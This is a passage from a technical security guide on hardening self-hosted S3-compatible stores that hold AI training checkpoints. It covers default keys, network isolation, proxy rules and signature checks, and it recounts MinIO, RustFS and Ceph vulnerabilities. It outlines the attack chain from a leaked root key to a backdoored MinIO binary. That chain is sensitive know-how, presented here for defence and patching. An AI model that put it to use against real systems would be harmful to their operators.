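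The closest measurement is for LiteLLM, an open-source gateway between companies' applications and the AI models they use. In February 2026 the security company Wiz found 3,074 LiteLLM gateways through Shodan, and 294 of them, nearly one in ten, accepted `sk-1234`, the example administrator key in the setup guide. The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234"* (2026) adds that 191 of the 294 had no key set and would have accepted any key, while the other 103 had kept the example value. Leaving the key unset was therefore the more common mistake, and MinIO and SeaweedFS both start with at most a warning when no key is set. Wiz's August scan found more than 85,000 instances, but most appeared to be decoys or test systems, so the results can't be used to show a trend. The one-in-ten rate also can't be applied to MinIO, because its users and installation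 methods are different.

Most documented leaks of AI data come from systems other than self-hosted S3-compatible stores. In October 2026, Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reported that Cybernews researchers had found an open bucket on Microsoft's Azure cloud belonging to the AI platform 302.ai. It held 17.6 million files and more than 144,000 chat logs, and nobody confirmed malicious access. Axios' *Researchers uncover servers filled with government secrets* (2024) describes two exposed databases at Veritone, a US government contractor, that held AI training data among roughly 1.6 billion documents. 404 Media's *Thousands of Internal AI Training Datasets, Tools Exposed to Anyone* covers machine-learning tools through which outsiders could reach models and datasets.

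Large totals such as the one in Security Affairs' *19.6 Billion Files Are Sitting Open on the Internet. No Password Required* are also weak evidence about self-hosted stores, since more than two-thirds of the exposed storage in that count was on Amazon's cloud. These cases show that AI data does get exposed, but not how likely a MinIO server holding checkpoints is to be exposed.

### Taking the ports off the public network

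Closing the ports comes first because it is quick and keeps outsiders away while the slower work goes on. On MinIO, `--address` sets where the S3 interface listens and `--console-address` does the same for the web console:

```
minio server --address 10.0.0.5:9000 \
             --console-address 10.0.0.5:9001  ...
```

In Docker, the published port needs the internal address in front of it, as in `-p 10.0.0.5:9000:9000`. A site that manages its store from the command line can turn off the MinIO console with `MINIO_BROWSER=off`. SeaweedFS serves S3 on port 8333 and its administration page on port 23646. The administration page needs its own password because it displays users' access and secret keys.

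Clients that lose network access to the store get a refused connection or a timeout, never an "access denied" reply. This usually affects remote staff, outside monitoring and partners using presigned URLs.

Default passwords are unsafe even on internal services. In November 2026 the security company CloudSEK examined the working files of an affiliate of the Rhysida ransomware group. ThreatRoundup's *A Rhysida Affiliate Left Its Whole Playbook on an Open Server* lists default passwords on an internal management service among the affiliate's ways in, along with leaked VPN passwords and unpatched software.

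### Named accounts before the new root key

On an empty store the administrator can set the root key first. On a store already in use, training jobs may be signing with the root key, and they would fail at their next save if it changed. They need accounts of their own beforehand. For the trainer in the example, whose policy is in a file called `trainer.json`:

```
mc admin policy create store run-a-trainer trainer.json
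mc admin user add store ACCESS_KEY SECRET_KEY
mc admin policy attach store run-a-trainer --user=ACCESS_KEY
```

The secret key has to go into the secrets manager immediately, because MinIO offers no way to retrieve it later. In MinIO's documentation, the next step is to attach the built-in `readwrite` policy, but that policy covers every bucket and would undo the separation between runs. SeaweedFS's `readwrite` role covers only the named bucket, though it also allows deletion.

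A new MinIO user has no permissions until a policy grants them, so a missing permission causes an `AccessDenied` error. Some of these errors appear only later. For example, a training job that can write objects but not list them will save checkpoints, then fail to find them when it restarts after a crash. Testing a new policy should therefore include resuming from a checkpoint as well as saving one.

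The administrator also needs a named account with MinIO's `consoleAdmin` policy. If the deployment uses an external login provider, MinIO disables its internal users, so this account has to come from the provider.

### Replacing the root key

The new root access key and secret key should both be random. MinIO recommends using only letters, digits, hyphens, underscores and full stops, which work however the value is delivered. RustFS warns against a slash in the access key, because SigV4 uses slashes to separate the parts of the credential scope. Standard Base64 text can contain slashes, so a randomly generated hexadecimal string is a better choice.

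A secrets manager can deliver the key as a file, which keeps it out of the environment. RustFS's container stops with an error if the file is empty or unreadable, or if the administrator has set both the file and the direct variable. If neither is set, however, the container starts with the default key, so a deployment that loses the whole setting reverts to `rustfsadmin`.

AIStor nodes have to restart together, because a node with the new key can't authenticate to nodes that still have the old one. RustFS nodes can restart one at a time if the administrator first sets `RUSTFS_RPC_SECRET` to the same value on every node, which separates internode authentication from the root key. The administrator then restarts each node only after `/health/ready` on the previous one returns status 200.

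Some restarts appear to succeed but keep the old key. `docker restart` reuses the environment the container was created with, so the administrator has to recreate the container to change the key. On Linux, `mc admin service restart` rereads only the file named in `MINIO_CONFIG_ENV_FILE`. A key set in `/etc/default/minio` takes effect only after a full restart of the system service on every node.

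The worst mistake when changing the root key is running AIStor's `helm upgrade` on Kubernetes without `--reuse-values`. This resets every other setting to the chart's default, including the store's name. Helm then deletes the existing object store resource and creates a new, empty one.

Changing the root password on AIStor logs out every console user and invalidates all temporary keys. Jobs using those keys get errors until they request new ones. Anything that still signs with the old root password also fails, including replication to other sites, storage tiers and Prometheus monitoring.

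### Switching root off

With the named administrator working, MinIO can refuse the root key for ordinary requests:

```
mc admin config set store api root_access=off
```

MinIO added a switch that disables the root key to the open-source server in `RELEASE.2023-05-04T21-44-30Z`, and changing it doesn't require a restart. RustFS recommends keeping its root key for administration, but its credential guide doesn't describe an equivalent switch.

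Switching root off also disables every access key created under it, along with its temporary keys and monitoring tokens. Affected programs get the message "Your account is disabled; please contact your administrator". Monitoring may go blank, so somebody should check the graphs afterwards.

Disabling root access locks everyone out if no other administrator exists. An operator can temporarily restore it by setting the environment variable `MINIO_API_ROOT_ACCESS` to `on`, then create another administrator. Anyone who controls the server's environment can also restore root access, so disabling it protects against a stolen root key but not against an intruder on the machine.

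AIStor nodes still use the root key among themselves, and it must still be secret and random. If the administrator leaves both root variables unset and root access off, AIStor can generate the key from an external key management service, which removes a password that people could leak. However, if AIStor uses a static encryption key instead of a full service, the generated root key can't be rotated, and replacing the static key would leave the server unable to read its own accounts and configuration.

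### Reading the reply to the old login

The last step is to try the default login from a machine that can reach the store:

```
mc alias set test https://store.internal:9000 minioadmin minioadmin
```

The reply matters, because several kinds of failure look alike at a glance.

| Reply | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Success | The default still works, perhaps because a restart kept the old settings |
| Timeout or refused connection | The test never reached the server and proves nothing about the key |
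| "Your account is disabled" | Root is off, but its name is still `minioadmin` and its password may be too |
| `SignatureDoesNotMatch` | An account named `minioadmin` exists, with a different password |
| `InvalidAccessKeyId` | No account has that name |

Only the last reply shows that the default key is completely gone. The same test should cover `rustfsadmin`, Amazon's example key and the key pair that comes with any bundle. On SeaweedFS, it should also include an unsigned request, sent using `aws` with `--no-sign-request`.

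A `SignatureDoesNotMatch` error when testing the default root keys does not show that a server is safe, because some signature flaws can be exploited without the account's password. An attacker needed only a valid access key (the account name) and a bucket name to exploit the chunked-upload flaw, CVE-2026-41145, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-41145* (2026) gives "the well-known default `minioadmin`" as an example of such a key. On an unpatched server, a root user with that name and a long random password was therefore as open to tampering as one with the default password.

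MinIO advises keeping `MINIO_ROOT_USER` unchanged when rotating the password, because site replication and every access key created by root depend on it. That is sensible if the name was random from the start. If a store still uses the default `minioadmin`, the administrator needs to change the name once, after recreating those keys under named users and planning for the interruption to replication.

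The patch is still necessary after the root user is given a random name. Every presigned URL contains the access key that signed it, so the new name will stay unknown only if nobody uses root to sign links or run jobs.

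## Closing the internal interfaces behind the 2023 MinIO credential leak

For more than three years, anyone who could reach a MinIO cluster could send a single unsigned request to an internal address and get back the root user's name and password in plain text. Even a random root key gave no protection against this. MinIO fixed the flaw, CVE-2023-28432, on 20 March 2023, and attackers were using it within about a week.

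### Why the servers of a cluster compare settings

All servers in a MinIO cluster need the same root key and the same list of drives before they can store anything. Each server uses the list to work out where an object's shards belong, so if an administrator mistypes one address on one machine, that machine may look for shards where the others never put them. When a server starts, it therefore runs a bootstrap check, which requests the other servers' settings and compares them with its own.

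CTFIOT, a Chinese site that republishes security articles, reproduces the code that answered these requests. The reply contained the addresses of the cluster's drives and a list of environment variables with their values. The code left out some variables that could differ between machines, but it included the root username and password, which have to match.

The code failed to verify who sent the request. The servers already shared the root key, so MinIO could have required requests to be signed with it. The reply didn't need to contain the password either, because two machines can confirm that they hold the same secret by comparing keyed hashes. According to SentinelOne's *CVE-2023-28432*, the fix added access control to the check between servers.

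The code returned only environment variables whose names begin with `MINIO_`, as Wiz's *CVE-2023-28432* also notes, though many descriptions of the flaw, including the official one, say the server returned all of them. The flaw could therefore expose an encryption key or a login provider's secret if the administrator had set it through one of MinIO's own variables, but not a cloud key stored in `AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY`.

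The CVE Program's *Minio Information Disclosure in Cluster Deployment* (2023) lists the affected versions as `RELEASE.2019-12-17T23-16-33Z` up to, but not including, `RELEASE.2023-03-20T20-16-18Z`. Only distributed deployments, in which several servers form one store, leaked their settings. A server that runs alone, even with many drives, has no peers to compare itself with.

Part of that range predates MinIO's 2021 licence change, and some organisations stayed on the older releases to keep the permissive Apache licence. MinIO's *Understanding the Attack Vector for CVE-2023-28432 and CVE-2023-28434* warns that the company does not backport these fixes to those releases. Servers running them therefore need a newer version, which comes under the new licence.

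The flaw has a CVSS score of 7.5, with a high impact on confidentiality and none on integrity or availability. Those ratings are accurate for the request itself, which only reads data, but anyone who has the root password can also replace or delete every checkpoint in the store. A team that prioritized fixes by integrity rating would have passed over this flaw, so it is safer to treat any credential leak as a threat to all three.

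### From a leaked password to the attacker's own program

MinIO fixed a related flaw, CVE-2023-28434, in the same release. It was in the code for browser uploads, in which a web page sends a file straight to a bucket. The security company Rapid7 (2023) describes how a crafted request could bypass the check that protects MinIO's internal buckets and put an object into any bucket. The attacker needed an account with permission on all buckets, and the console's interface had to be enabled.

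TechRadar's *MinIO storage system exploited by hackers to target corporate networks* gives this flaw a score of 8.8, higher than the password leak's, although it is much harder to exploit. MinIO keeps its accounts and configuration in the internal buckets, so a user who could write to all ordinary buckets might have become an administrator. This probably explains the high score.

Taken literally, the advisory's badly worded workaround is to enable browser access and turn off `MINIO_BROWSER=off`, which would leave the vulnerable interface running. The intended advice is probably to set `MINIO_BROWSER=off` until the server has the fix, since the attack needs the console's interface.

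The step from a stolen password to code running on the server used an ordinary MinIO feature. An administrator can update a cluster with one command, and that command accepts an alternative download address, which is useful at sites that keep their own copies of releases. Security Joes' *New Attack Vector In The Cloud* (2023) sets out how attackers could use it:

1. They read the root key through the bootstrap check.
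2. They log in with MinIO's normal administration client.
3. They start an update and give the address of a server they control.
4. MinIO replaces its own program with the one it downloads.

Only the first of these steps needs a flaw. The browser-upload flaw doesn't appear in the sequence, although Security Joes names it as part of the chain. An attacker who already has the root key has no obvious need for it. *MinIO CVE-2023-28432 & 自更新 RCE 分析*, a Chinese-language analysis by exp10it, also pairs the leak with the self-update. An administrator who fixed only the browser-upload flaw would therefore not have broken the chain.

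The replacement program, Evil_MinIO, was a modified copy of MinIO that somebody had published on GitHub with a step-by-step guide. It served objects normally but also ran commands sent in specially marked web requests, using the permissions of the account that started MinIO. The public guide meant that repeating the attack took little skill, although MinIO called it "highly sophisticated".

### The record of exploitation in 2023

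The first reports came from GreyNoise, a company that runs sensors across the internet to record scanning and attacks. GreyNoise saw attackers using the password leak and also found a vulnerable version of MinIO in OpenAI's example code for developers of ChatGPT plugins. OpenAI had just introduced these plugins to let ChatGPT fetch live data, and the example code used a MinIO container image from March 2022. The CVE record linked to GreyNoise's article by 27 March, a week after the fix.

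GreyNoise had no evidence that anyone was specifically targeting these plugins, but it worried that people who scan the whole internet for a flaw attack whatever they find, including a developer's half-finished experiment. It reported the problem to the project on GitHub. The warning about the image was sound, but a vulnerable image leaks data only when run as part of a cluster, and people usually run example code as a single server. The example was more dangerous as a template, because developers who built a real cluster from it would have copied the flaw.

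CISA added the password leak to its KEV catalogue on 21 April 2023. The entry, as reproduced by GCVE, gives 12 May as the deadline for applying the update and lists use by ransomware groups as unknown. CISA later described exploitation as active and the attack as automatable in the CVE record.

On 4 September 2023, Security Joes published its account of the one intrusion it had seen. The victim ran MinIO on a virtual machine rented from Amazon. Attackers first persuaded an engineer to change the installed version. The company's monitoring then detected MinIO running shell commands and trying to download Python scripts, which an object store does not need to do. The investigators examined the program and found the Evil_MinIO backdoor. The engineer had started MinIO as the machine's root user, so the backdoor gave the attackers full control of the machine.

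The attackers' tools were not specific to storage. One script collected details of the machine, which the attackers' server used to determine whether the victim was worth more effort. Another scanned the network for other hosts and open ports. At an AI company, that scan could have found the GPU cluster, since training machines and their checkpoint store must be able to reach each other.

It is unclear how far the attackers got. Security Joes says in its summary that its automated defences stopped the commands from running, but the body of its report describes MinIO executing some of them. The defences probably blocked the attack only after some commands had run. Security Joes doesn't report any stolen data, and Wiz's *Evil_MinIO campaign* (2023) lists both the attacker and the impact as unknown.

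Later accounts differ on how the intrusion began. HKCERT says the engineer was talked into downgrading MinIO. Dark Reading's *MinIO Cyberattack Showcases Fresh Corporate Cloud Vector* (2023) describes the supposed update as the backdoored program itself. Security Joes says the attackers convinced the engineer to update MinIO "to a vulnerable version", but doesn't name the version the server ran before. If that version already had the fix, any vulnerable version would have been older, so "downgrade" is a reasonable inference, but only an inference. Dark Reading's account fits the rest of Security Joes' report less well, because the attackers would not have needed a flaw to install the backdoor if the engineer had installed it directly.

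The accounts also differ on the number of victims. MinIO wrote that an unknown attacker had hit "publicly available MinIO object storage clusters", but it cited Security Joes, which had seen only one incident. The GreyNoise sightings and the KEV listing support the broader claim for the password leak, which attackers did use against servers on the public internet. The full chain, which ends in a replaced program, is known from one reported case. GreyNoise was still recording regular probes for vulnerable MinIO servers when it published an update in its *Tagvent 2023* (2023) series.

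MinIO pointed out that the fix had been available for more than five months by September, and that customers registered with its support service had received notices. People running the free edition had to watch for releases themselves. Upgrading didn't change a stolen password, so any cluster that was exposed while running an affected version needs a new root password and a check for intruders as well as the patch.

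### RustFS used the same password everywhere

Servers in a RustFS cluster communicate through gRPC, a common system for remote function calls. Unlike MinIO's bootstrap check, this interface required a credential. But the credential was a fixed string in the public source code, identical in every installation, and administrators could not change it.

This was CVE-2025-68926, with a severity score of 9.8. NVD's *CVE-2025-68926 Detail* (2025) says anyone who could reach the gRPC port could destroy data and change policies. The attacker had to read the source code but didn't need an account. OSV's *GHSA-h956-rh7x-ppgj* (2025) lists more than 50 functions that the token gave access to, including ones that read and write stored data, delete whole buckets and load users' credentials. The flaw affected versions from `1.0.0-alpha.13` until `1.0.0-alpha.78` fixed it in December 2025.

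When the researchers sent a request with no token or a wrong one, the server returned an authentication error. An auditor who tried only those two cases could have missed the flaw and reported that the interface was protected.

RustFS made a similar mistake in the replacement. Servers now signed their internal requests with a shared secret that administrators could set. According to the CVE Program's *RustFS* (2026), if a cluster had neither a dedicated internode secret nor its own S3 secret key, the server signed with the public default `rustfsadmin`. An attacker who could reach such a cluster could pose as one of its servers. This flaw, CVE-2026-45039, also scored 9.8. Version `1.0.0-beta.2` fixed it in May 2026, and RustFS now refuses to derive an internode secret from the default key.

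The public record contains no attacks using either flaw. The CVE Program's *CVE-2025-68926* (2025), which covers the fixed token, includes a CISA assessment from the day of publication. CISA found a working demonstration but no active exploitation. It also found no exploitation of CVE-2026-45039, but it checked only two days after the disclosure.

### Too much power behind MinIO's internal login

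In CVE-2026-42600, the path flaw in MinIO, the servers did properly check the caller's credential, a token signed with the root password. GitLab says an attacker could get such a token by stealing the root key or by taking over any server in the cluster, since each server has the key. SILO adds a third way, intercepting internal traffic that the administrator has not encrypted.

The vulnerable function, `ReadMultiple`, let one server read several files from another. It joined the requested file names to the drive's path without checking that the result was still on the drive. A name containing `../` sequences could therefore reach any file on the machine that the MinIO process could read.

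Someone with the root key can already download every checkpoint. The flaw, which scores only 4.9, also gives them access to secrets outside the store. On a machine where MinIO runs under its own account, the attacker could read files belonging to that account, such as the private key of the server's TLS certificate. Where MinIO runs as root in a container, as its official image long did by default, the attacker could also read Kubernetes service-account tokens, which can give access to the rest of the cluster. Replacing the root key afterwards doesn't revoke any of these secrets.

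SILO first added checks to `ReadMultiple`. Its maintainer then found that no part of the server had called the function since September 2024. It had stayed in the code for well over a year, and attackers could still reach it over the network. SILO deleted it along with about a thousand lines of related code. MinIO had also removed the function in its own fix.

SILO then audited every other internal function that takes a file path, and published the results as SILO's *SN-2026-002* (2026). It found twelve further defects, all inherited from MinIO. Servers in a cluster can send each other file paths by four routes:

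| Route | Functions | Covered by MinIO's general path check |
|---|---|---|
| In the address of a web request | 9 | yes |
| In the body of a web request | 4 | no |
| Over a long-lived connection, to the storage layer | 18 | no |
| Over a long-lived connection, to the bucket functions | 5 | no |

The general check dates from 2017 and examines only the address of each web request. The code that handles the drives, from 2018, relies on an earlier check of the path. In 2023 MinIO moved much of its internal traffic to long-lived connections. A server opens each connection with one web request, and the messages that follow never pass through the general check. Each part was reasonable when it was written, but together they left 27 of the 36 functions unprotected.

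SILO's developers confirmed on a running storage layer that a caller with the internal credential could write files outside the drives or delete a directory tree there. The caller could also move MinIO's internal bucket, with all its accounts and settings, into an ordinary bucket where a normal download would fetch it. Two requests made the server reserve far more memory than it needed, 64 GiB in one case, and a third crashed the process.

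Another defect hid damaged data. If a part of an object was recorded with a negative size, the server accepted any shard of that part as complete, even an empty file, and the background repair skipped it. A checkpoint could gradually become corrupted while the cluster reported it as healthy.

As with CVE-2026-42600, the attacker first needed the internal credential. The audit therefore mainly helps limit the damage after a root key leaks or an attacker takes over one server. SILO shipped the fixes in `RELEASE.2026-08-04T00-00-00Z`. Its developers compared the affected functions with MinIO's and found them unchanged, so MinIO's last open-source release has the same twelve defects.

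The fixes check the text of a path but not where symbolic links, which are files that point to another location, lead. A link inside a drive directory could still lead out of it. Administrators can close this gap by making sure those directories contain only what the server puts there.

### Ceph trusted every client with its configuration

A Ceph cluster consists of several kinds of daemon, so it has no single internal interface. The daemons include monitors, which track the cluster's state, and managers, which handle administration and metrics. The S3 gateway, RGW, is a client of these daemons. The daemons, RGW and any other machine that uses Ceph storage directly log in with keys from Cephx, Ceph's own authentication system.

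In April 2020, Olle Segerdahl of the Finnish security company F-Secure found that Ceph's monitors and managers did not always check logged-in clients' permissions. F-Secure's *Ceph Authorization Bypass* (2020) explains that the manager accepted an administrative message before the permission check if the message included the cluster's identifier, as such messages usually do. An attacker could exploit this with an unmodified Ceph client. In the monitor, an exception for older clients opened three administrative commands to every logged-in client. Vyas (2020) announced the flaw for Red Hat in *CVE-2020-10736 ceph* and noted that permission to read from the monitor was enough to change its settings.

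The attack therefore required a Cephx key, not an S3 access key. Any Cephx key would work, including that of a container that only mounts a Ceph volume. If a site's training jobs read their data from such volumes and saved checkpoints through S3, a compromised job could have changed the configuration of the cluster that holds the checkpoints.

Ceph fixed the flaw in version 15.2.2. F-Secure lists 15.1.0 as the first affected version, while *CVE-2020-10736* (2020), from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, lists 15.2.0 and gives a severity score of 8.0. Both can be right, because Ceph uses numbers such as 15.1 for release candidates.

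A second Ceph flaw from the same year shows why the internal network needs protection. According to Launchpad's *CVE 2020-25660*, someone who could listen to traffic on the cluster's network could record a client's login and reuse it. A flaw from 2018 had returned with a new version of Ceph's protocol. Ceph 14.2.14 and 15.2.6 fix it.

### Which controls would have helped

| Flaw | What the attacker needed | Would closing internal interfaces to S3 clients have stopped it? |
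|---|---|---|
| CVE-2023-28432 (MinIO) | a connection to the server | yes |
| CVE-2025-68926 (RustFS) | a connection, and the public token | yes |
| CVE-2026-45039 (RustFS) | a connection to a cluster with no secret of its own | yes |
| CVE-2026-42600 and SN-2026-002 (MinIO) | the root key or control of one server | yes for a stolen key, no for a captured server |
| CVE-2020-10736 (Ceph) | any Cephx key | only if the key's holder had no need of the Ceph network |

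Network isolation completely stops three of the flaws, the same three that attackers could exploit without a real credential. This is a good reason to prioritize it over other hardening. Patches close the known flaws, but the MinIO leak went unfixed for more than three years, during which only network isolation could protect a cluster.

### When internal traffic and S3 share a port

The obvious approach is to put internal traffic on its own port and block that port for everyone except the cluster's servers. This is fairly easy with Ceph, because S3 clients need to reach only the gateway and a firewall can block their access to everything else. According to Ceph's *Network Configuration Reference*, the monitors listen on ports 3300 and 6789, and the other daemons use ports between 6800 and 7568 by default.

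Training machines that also mount Ceph volumes need access to the monitors and the daemons that hold the data, but F-Secure advises opening the managers only to administrators and cluster servers. Mirantis, a vendor of Kubernetes platforms, lists some Kubernetes volume plug-ins among the manager's users, so blocking all other access to the managers could stop Kubernetes from creating volumes.

Ceph can also use two networks, one for clients and one for copying data between drives. This separation provides limited security because the second network carries only the storage daemons' copying, recovery and status traffic. The monitors remain on the client network, where an attack on them, such as CVE-2020-10736, would have worked just as well. Ceph's current documentation advises most sites against using two networks because of the added complexity.

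MinIO and RustFS are harder to isolate because internal requests and S3 requests arrive on the same port, normally 9000. A firewall that filters only by port must allow a training machine to send both or neither. RustFS also listens on all network interfaces by default. The usual solution is to block clients from that port and have them connect to a reverse proxy, which forwards S3 requests and rejects internal ones. The servers connect to each other directly over a private network.

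On MinIO and SILO, the internal addresses all begin with `/minio/`. In nginx, a widely used proxy, the rules could look like this:

```
client_max_body_size    0;
proxy_request_buffering off;
proxy_set_header        Host $http_host;

location /minio/health/ { proxy_pass https://minio_nodes; }
location /minio/        { return 403 "blocked by proxy\n"; }
location /              { proxy_pass https://minio_nodes; }
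```

The proxy lets health checks through, blocks everything else under `/minio/` and forwards all other requests. Without the first three lines, nginx rejects uploads larger than one megabyte, saves each checkpoint to its own disk before forwarding it, and changes the host name that the client signed, so every signature check fails.

Blocking the whole prefix is safer than listing known bad addresses. SentinelOne recommends blocking the address of the bootstrap check but leaves out a version number that the real address contains, so a rule that matched its text exactly would have blocked nothing. A list would also have missed `ReadMultiple`, which nobody outside MinIO had reason to worry about before 2026.

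The wider rule also blocks MinIO's administration commands, including the self-update that installed Evil_MinIO, because they use addresses under `/minio/` too. An attacker on a training machine therefore can't run them, even with the root key. Administrators have to run them from a machine on the private network. Monitoring and replication between sites may also need exceptions, limited to the machines that use them. At sites that put the bucket's name in the host name, the rule also blocks any object whose name begins with `minio/`.

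For RustFS, the proxy can refuse gRPC requests, because S3 clients never send them. These requests have a content type that begins with `application/grpc`. RustFS is changing quickly, so an administrator should check the documentation of the installed release for other internal addresses.

The proxy works only if clients can't go around it. The firewall on each storage server should accept connections to port 9000 only from the proxy and the other storage servers. In Kubernetes, a network policy can enforce the same rule.

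A single proxy would be a bottleneck for a store with hundreds of gigabits per second of bandwidth, such as Sandia's, and could slow down checkpoints. Running a small proxy on every storage server avoids this, since each one handles only that server's share of the traffic. The proxies take some processor time on machines that are already busy encoding shards.

### Encrypting and authenticating traffic between servers

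Ordinary TLS between the storage servers stops anyone on the network from copying an internal token, which removes one of the three ways into CVE-2026-42600. Mutual TLS also proves to a server that the caller belongs to the cluster, because the caller has to present a certificate too. This would have stopped the MinIO leak and both RustFS flaws, regardless of any mistakes the software made with its own tokens. It doesn't help against a compromised server, which has a valid certificate.

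The shared port also complicates mutual TLS, because if port 9000 requires a certificate from every caller, every S3 client needs one too, unless all clients go through the proxy. If the storage software has no setting for mutual TLS between its servers, an encrypted tunnel such as WireGuard gives similar protection. Each server accepts internal traffic only through the tunnel, and only machines with a known key can join it.

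Ceph's daemons authenticate each other with Cephx, so certificates are less important, but Ceph does not encrypt traffic between daemons by default. Red Hat's *Appendix B. Ceph network configuration options* gives the default setting for this traffic as `crc secure`, and Ceph prefers the mode listed first. The `crc` mode detects accidental damage but leaves the data readable. Setting `ms_cluster_mode` to `secure` encrypts the traffic but uses somewhat more processor time.

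### Leaving less for a leak or a backdoor to use

Keeping secrets in files helps against some leaks, such as crash reports and container listings that include the environment. It would have helped less against CVE-2023-28432, which exposed MinIO's environment variables. MinIO's settings file supplies those variables, so secrets stored in it can also end up in the environment. Before relying on a file, an administrator needs to know whether the server reads the secret directly or copies it into the environment first.

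Giving the server fewer secrets is more effective. A storage server's environment variables should contain no keys for other systems, and its root password should work only on that store. If a site uses one root password for several clusters, a leak from the least important test cluster also exposes the checkpoints.

Three further measures would have limited Evil_MinIO. The first is to run the server under its own account, never as root. The second is to deny that account permission to change the MinIO program file, so that a self-update fails. The third, which then becomes necessary, is to install updates through the system's package manager or a new container image, as most sites prefer.

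The third measure is to restrict the connections that storage servers can open. Clients start all S3 traffic, so a storage server rarely needs to contact a training machine or the internet. A firewall that blocks such outgoing connections would have stopped the server from downloading the attackers' program, and later from fetching their scripts and scanning the network. Sites that replicate to another location or use an outside login provider need exceptions for those addresses.

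### Testing from a training machine

A test from the administrator's own computer proves little, because that computer probably has access that the training machines should not. The test should run on a training machine, and preferably inside a training container, since Kubernetes can apply different rules to containers than to their host:

```
nc -zvw3 10.0.0.5 9000
curl -i https://store.internal/minio/health/live
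curl -i https://store.internal/minio/bootstrap/filter-test
```

The first command tries to reach a storage server directly and should fail. The second should return status 200, which confirms that the machine can reach the store through the proxy. Otherwise, the first command could have failed just because the network was down. The third requests an internal address that doesn't exist and should return a 403 status with the text "blocked by proxy". The text shows that the proxy blocked the request. MinIO also returns 403 for requests it refuses, but a reply from MinIO means that the request passed the filter.

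The address is made up because a real request to the bootstrap check on a vulnerable server would print the root password on a training machine's screen and might also save it in a log. The release number already shows whether a server has that flaw.

The first command has to cover every storage server, including any IPv6 address, because firewall rules for IPv4 often don't apply to IPv6. On Ceph, it should also try port 3300 on each monitor, and the connection should fail from any machine that uses only S3. New servers are the most likely to break the isolation because somebody has to remember to give them the same firewall rules, so the procedure for adding a server should include the test.

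## Checking that every request is properly signed

A firewall can block a store's internal interfaces, but training machines still need its S3 interface, so an intruder on a training machine can reach that interface too. Only the signature on a request distinguishes the owner of an access key from someone who just knows the key's name. From May 2023 to April 2026, MinIO's code accepted certain uploads without checking the signature. Both Ceph and MinIO also had flaws in which the server checked the signature but acted on parts of the request that the signature didn't cover.

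### Several ways to send the same file

The basic form of SigV4 includes a hash of the request body in the signed text. This works well for small files, but the client has to read a large file twice, once to compute the hash and once to send it. Tigris, an object storage company, points out that both client and server have to buffer the whole body under this method.

Amazon therefore offers alternatives, and the client announces its choice in the header `x-amz-content-sha256`. AWS's *Authenticating Requests* lists these values, among others:

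| Header value | How the body travels | What protects it from tampering |
|---|---|---|
| the actual hash | in one piece | the signed hash |
| `UNSIGNED-PAYLOAD` | in one piece | encryption in transit only |
| `STREAMING-AWS4-HMAC-SHA256-PAYLOAD` | in chunks | a signature on each chunk |
| `STREAMING-AWS4-HMAC-SHA256-PAYLOAD-TRAILER` | in chunks, then a checksum | a signature on each chunk and on the checksum |
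| `STREAMING-UNSIGNED-PAYLOAD-TRAILER` | in chunks, then a checksum | encryption in transit only |

Signed chunks form a chain. In simplified form:

```
signature 0 = signature of the request's headers
signature n = HMAC(signing key,
                   date + scope + signature n-1 + hash of chunk n)
```

Each chunk's signature depends on the signature before it, so nobody without the key can change, drop or reorder a chunk unnoticed. The server can check every chunk as it arrives.

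The unsigned mode with a trailer leaves out the chain of chunk signatures, which saves work. Instead, the client computes a checksum such as CRC32 while it sends the chunks and adds it at the end. The checksum catches accidental damage, but anyone can compute a CRC32, so someone who alters the body can alter the checksum to match.

"Unsigned" in the mode's name refers only to the body. The request still has an ordinary signature over its method, path and headers, which the server must check. In MinIO's bypasses, the server skipped that check.

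MinIO has separate routines for storing a single object, storing one part of a large object, and unpacking an archive into many objects. Large checkpoints normally arrive in parts. Each routine works out which mode the client chose and runs the matching check, so a programmer who adds a mode has to add it to every routine. If the programmer forgets one, uploads from honest clients still succeed because their signatures are valid, and only a test with a bad signature reveals the omission.

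### One upload mode, three bypasses

MinIO's developers added the unsigned-trailer mode on 6 May 2023 and first shipped it in `RELEASE.2023-05-18T00-05-36Z`. For almost two years, a client could use it with an invented secret key. GCVE's *MinIO performs incomplete signature validation for unsigned-trailer uploads* (2025) says an attacker needed only the name of a bucket and the access key of an account that could write to it.

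That flaw was CVE-2025-31489. According to Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-31489* (2025), MinIO fixed it in `RELEASE.2025-04-03T14-56-28Z`. GCVE's version data lists every earlier release as affected, but releases before May 2023 didn't have this upload mode, so they can't have had the flaw.

The fix was incomplete. Arvin Shivram of Brutecat Security found two remaining ways to use the same mode without a valid signature, and MinIO disclosed them in April 2026.

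CVE-2026-40344 was in MinIO's archive routine, which MinIO calls Snowball. The routine chose its signature check from a list of modes, but that list didn't include the new mode. OSV's *MinIO has an Unauthenticated Object Write via Missing Signature Verification* (2026) explains that the program therefore unpacked the archive without checking the signature. It had already looked up the account named in the request and confirmed that the account's policy allowed writing, but it never checked that the request came from that account.

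Each file in the archive became a separate object, so an attacker could have replaced all of a run's checkpoints with one forged request. SILO's *CVE-2026-40344* requires that the unpacking code must not have read any bytes if authentication fails. SILO's developers ruled out unpacking first and deleting the objects after a failed check, because it is much harder to prove that such a cleanup is complete.

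CVE-2026-41145 affected the other two routines. A client can put its access key and signature in the `Authorization` header or, as in a presigned URL, in the query string. GCVE's *MinIO has an Unauthenticated Object Write via Query-String Credential Signature Bypass* (2026) shows that MinIO checked the signature only if the header was present. A condition of this kind makes sense because a bucket policy may allow anonymous uploads, which have no signature to check.

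But the code that identified the account also looked in the query string. When a request named an account only there, MinIO skipped the signature check, as it would for an anonymous request, then stored the object with the named account's permissions.

The advisories together give these dates for when a forged signature in this mode stopped working in a fully updated server:

| Upload routine | Access key in the header | Access key in the query string |
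|---|---|---|
| Single object | April 2025 | April 2026 |
| Part of a large object | April 2025 | April 2026 |
| Archive | April 2026 | April 2026 |

The faulty header condition was probably part of the 2025 repair, which would explain why that repair worked for one position of the access key but not the other. Both 2026 advisories still correctly date their flaws to May 2023, because no release in between checked the missing cases. According to SILO, the 2025 code change also unintentionally exposed a weakness in the permission check for retention locks.

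SILO's developers moved the signature check into the code that reads unsigned-trailer bodies, which all three routines share, rather than adding the missing condition to each routine. Any future upload routine that uses this code will also get the check. Anonymous uploads still work where a bucket policy permits them, but SILO now refuses any unsigned-trailer request with credentials in the query string, even if the signature is valid.

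### What an attacker could write

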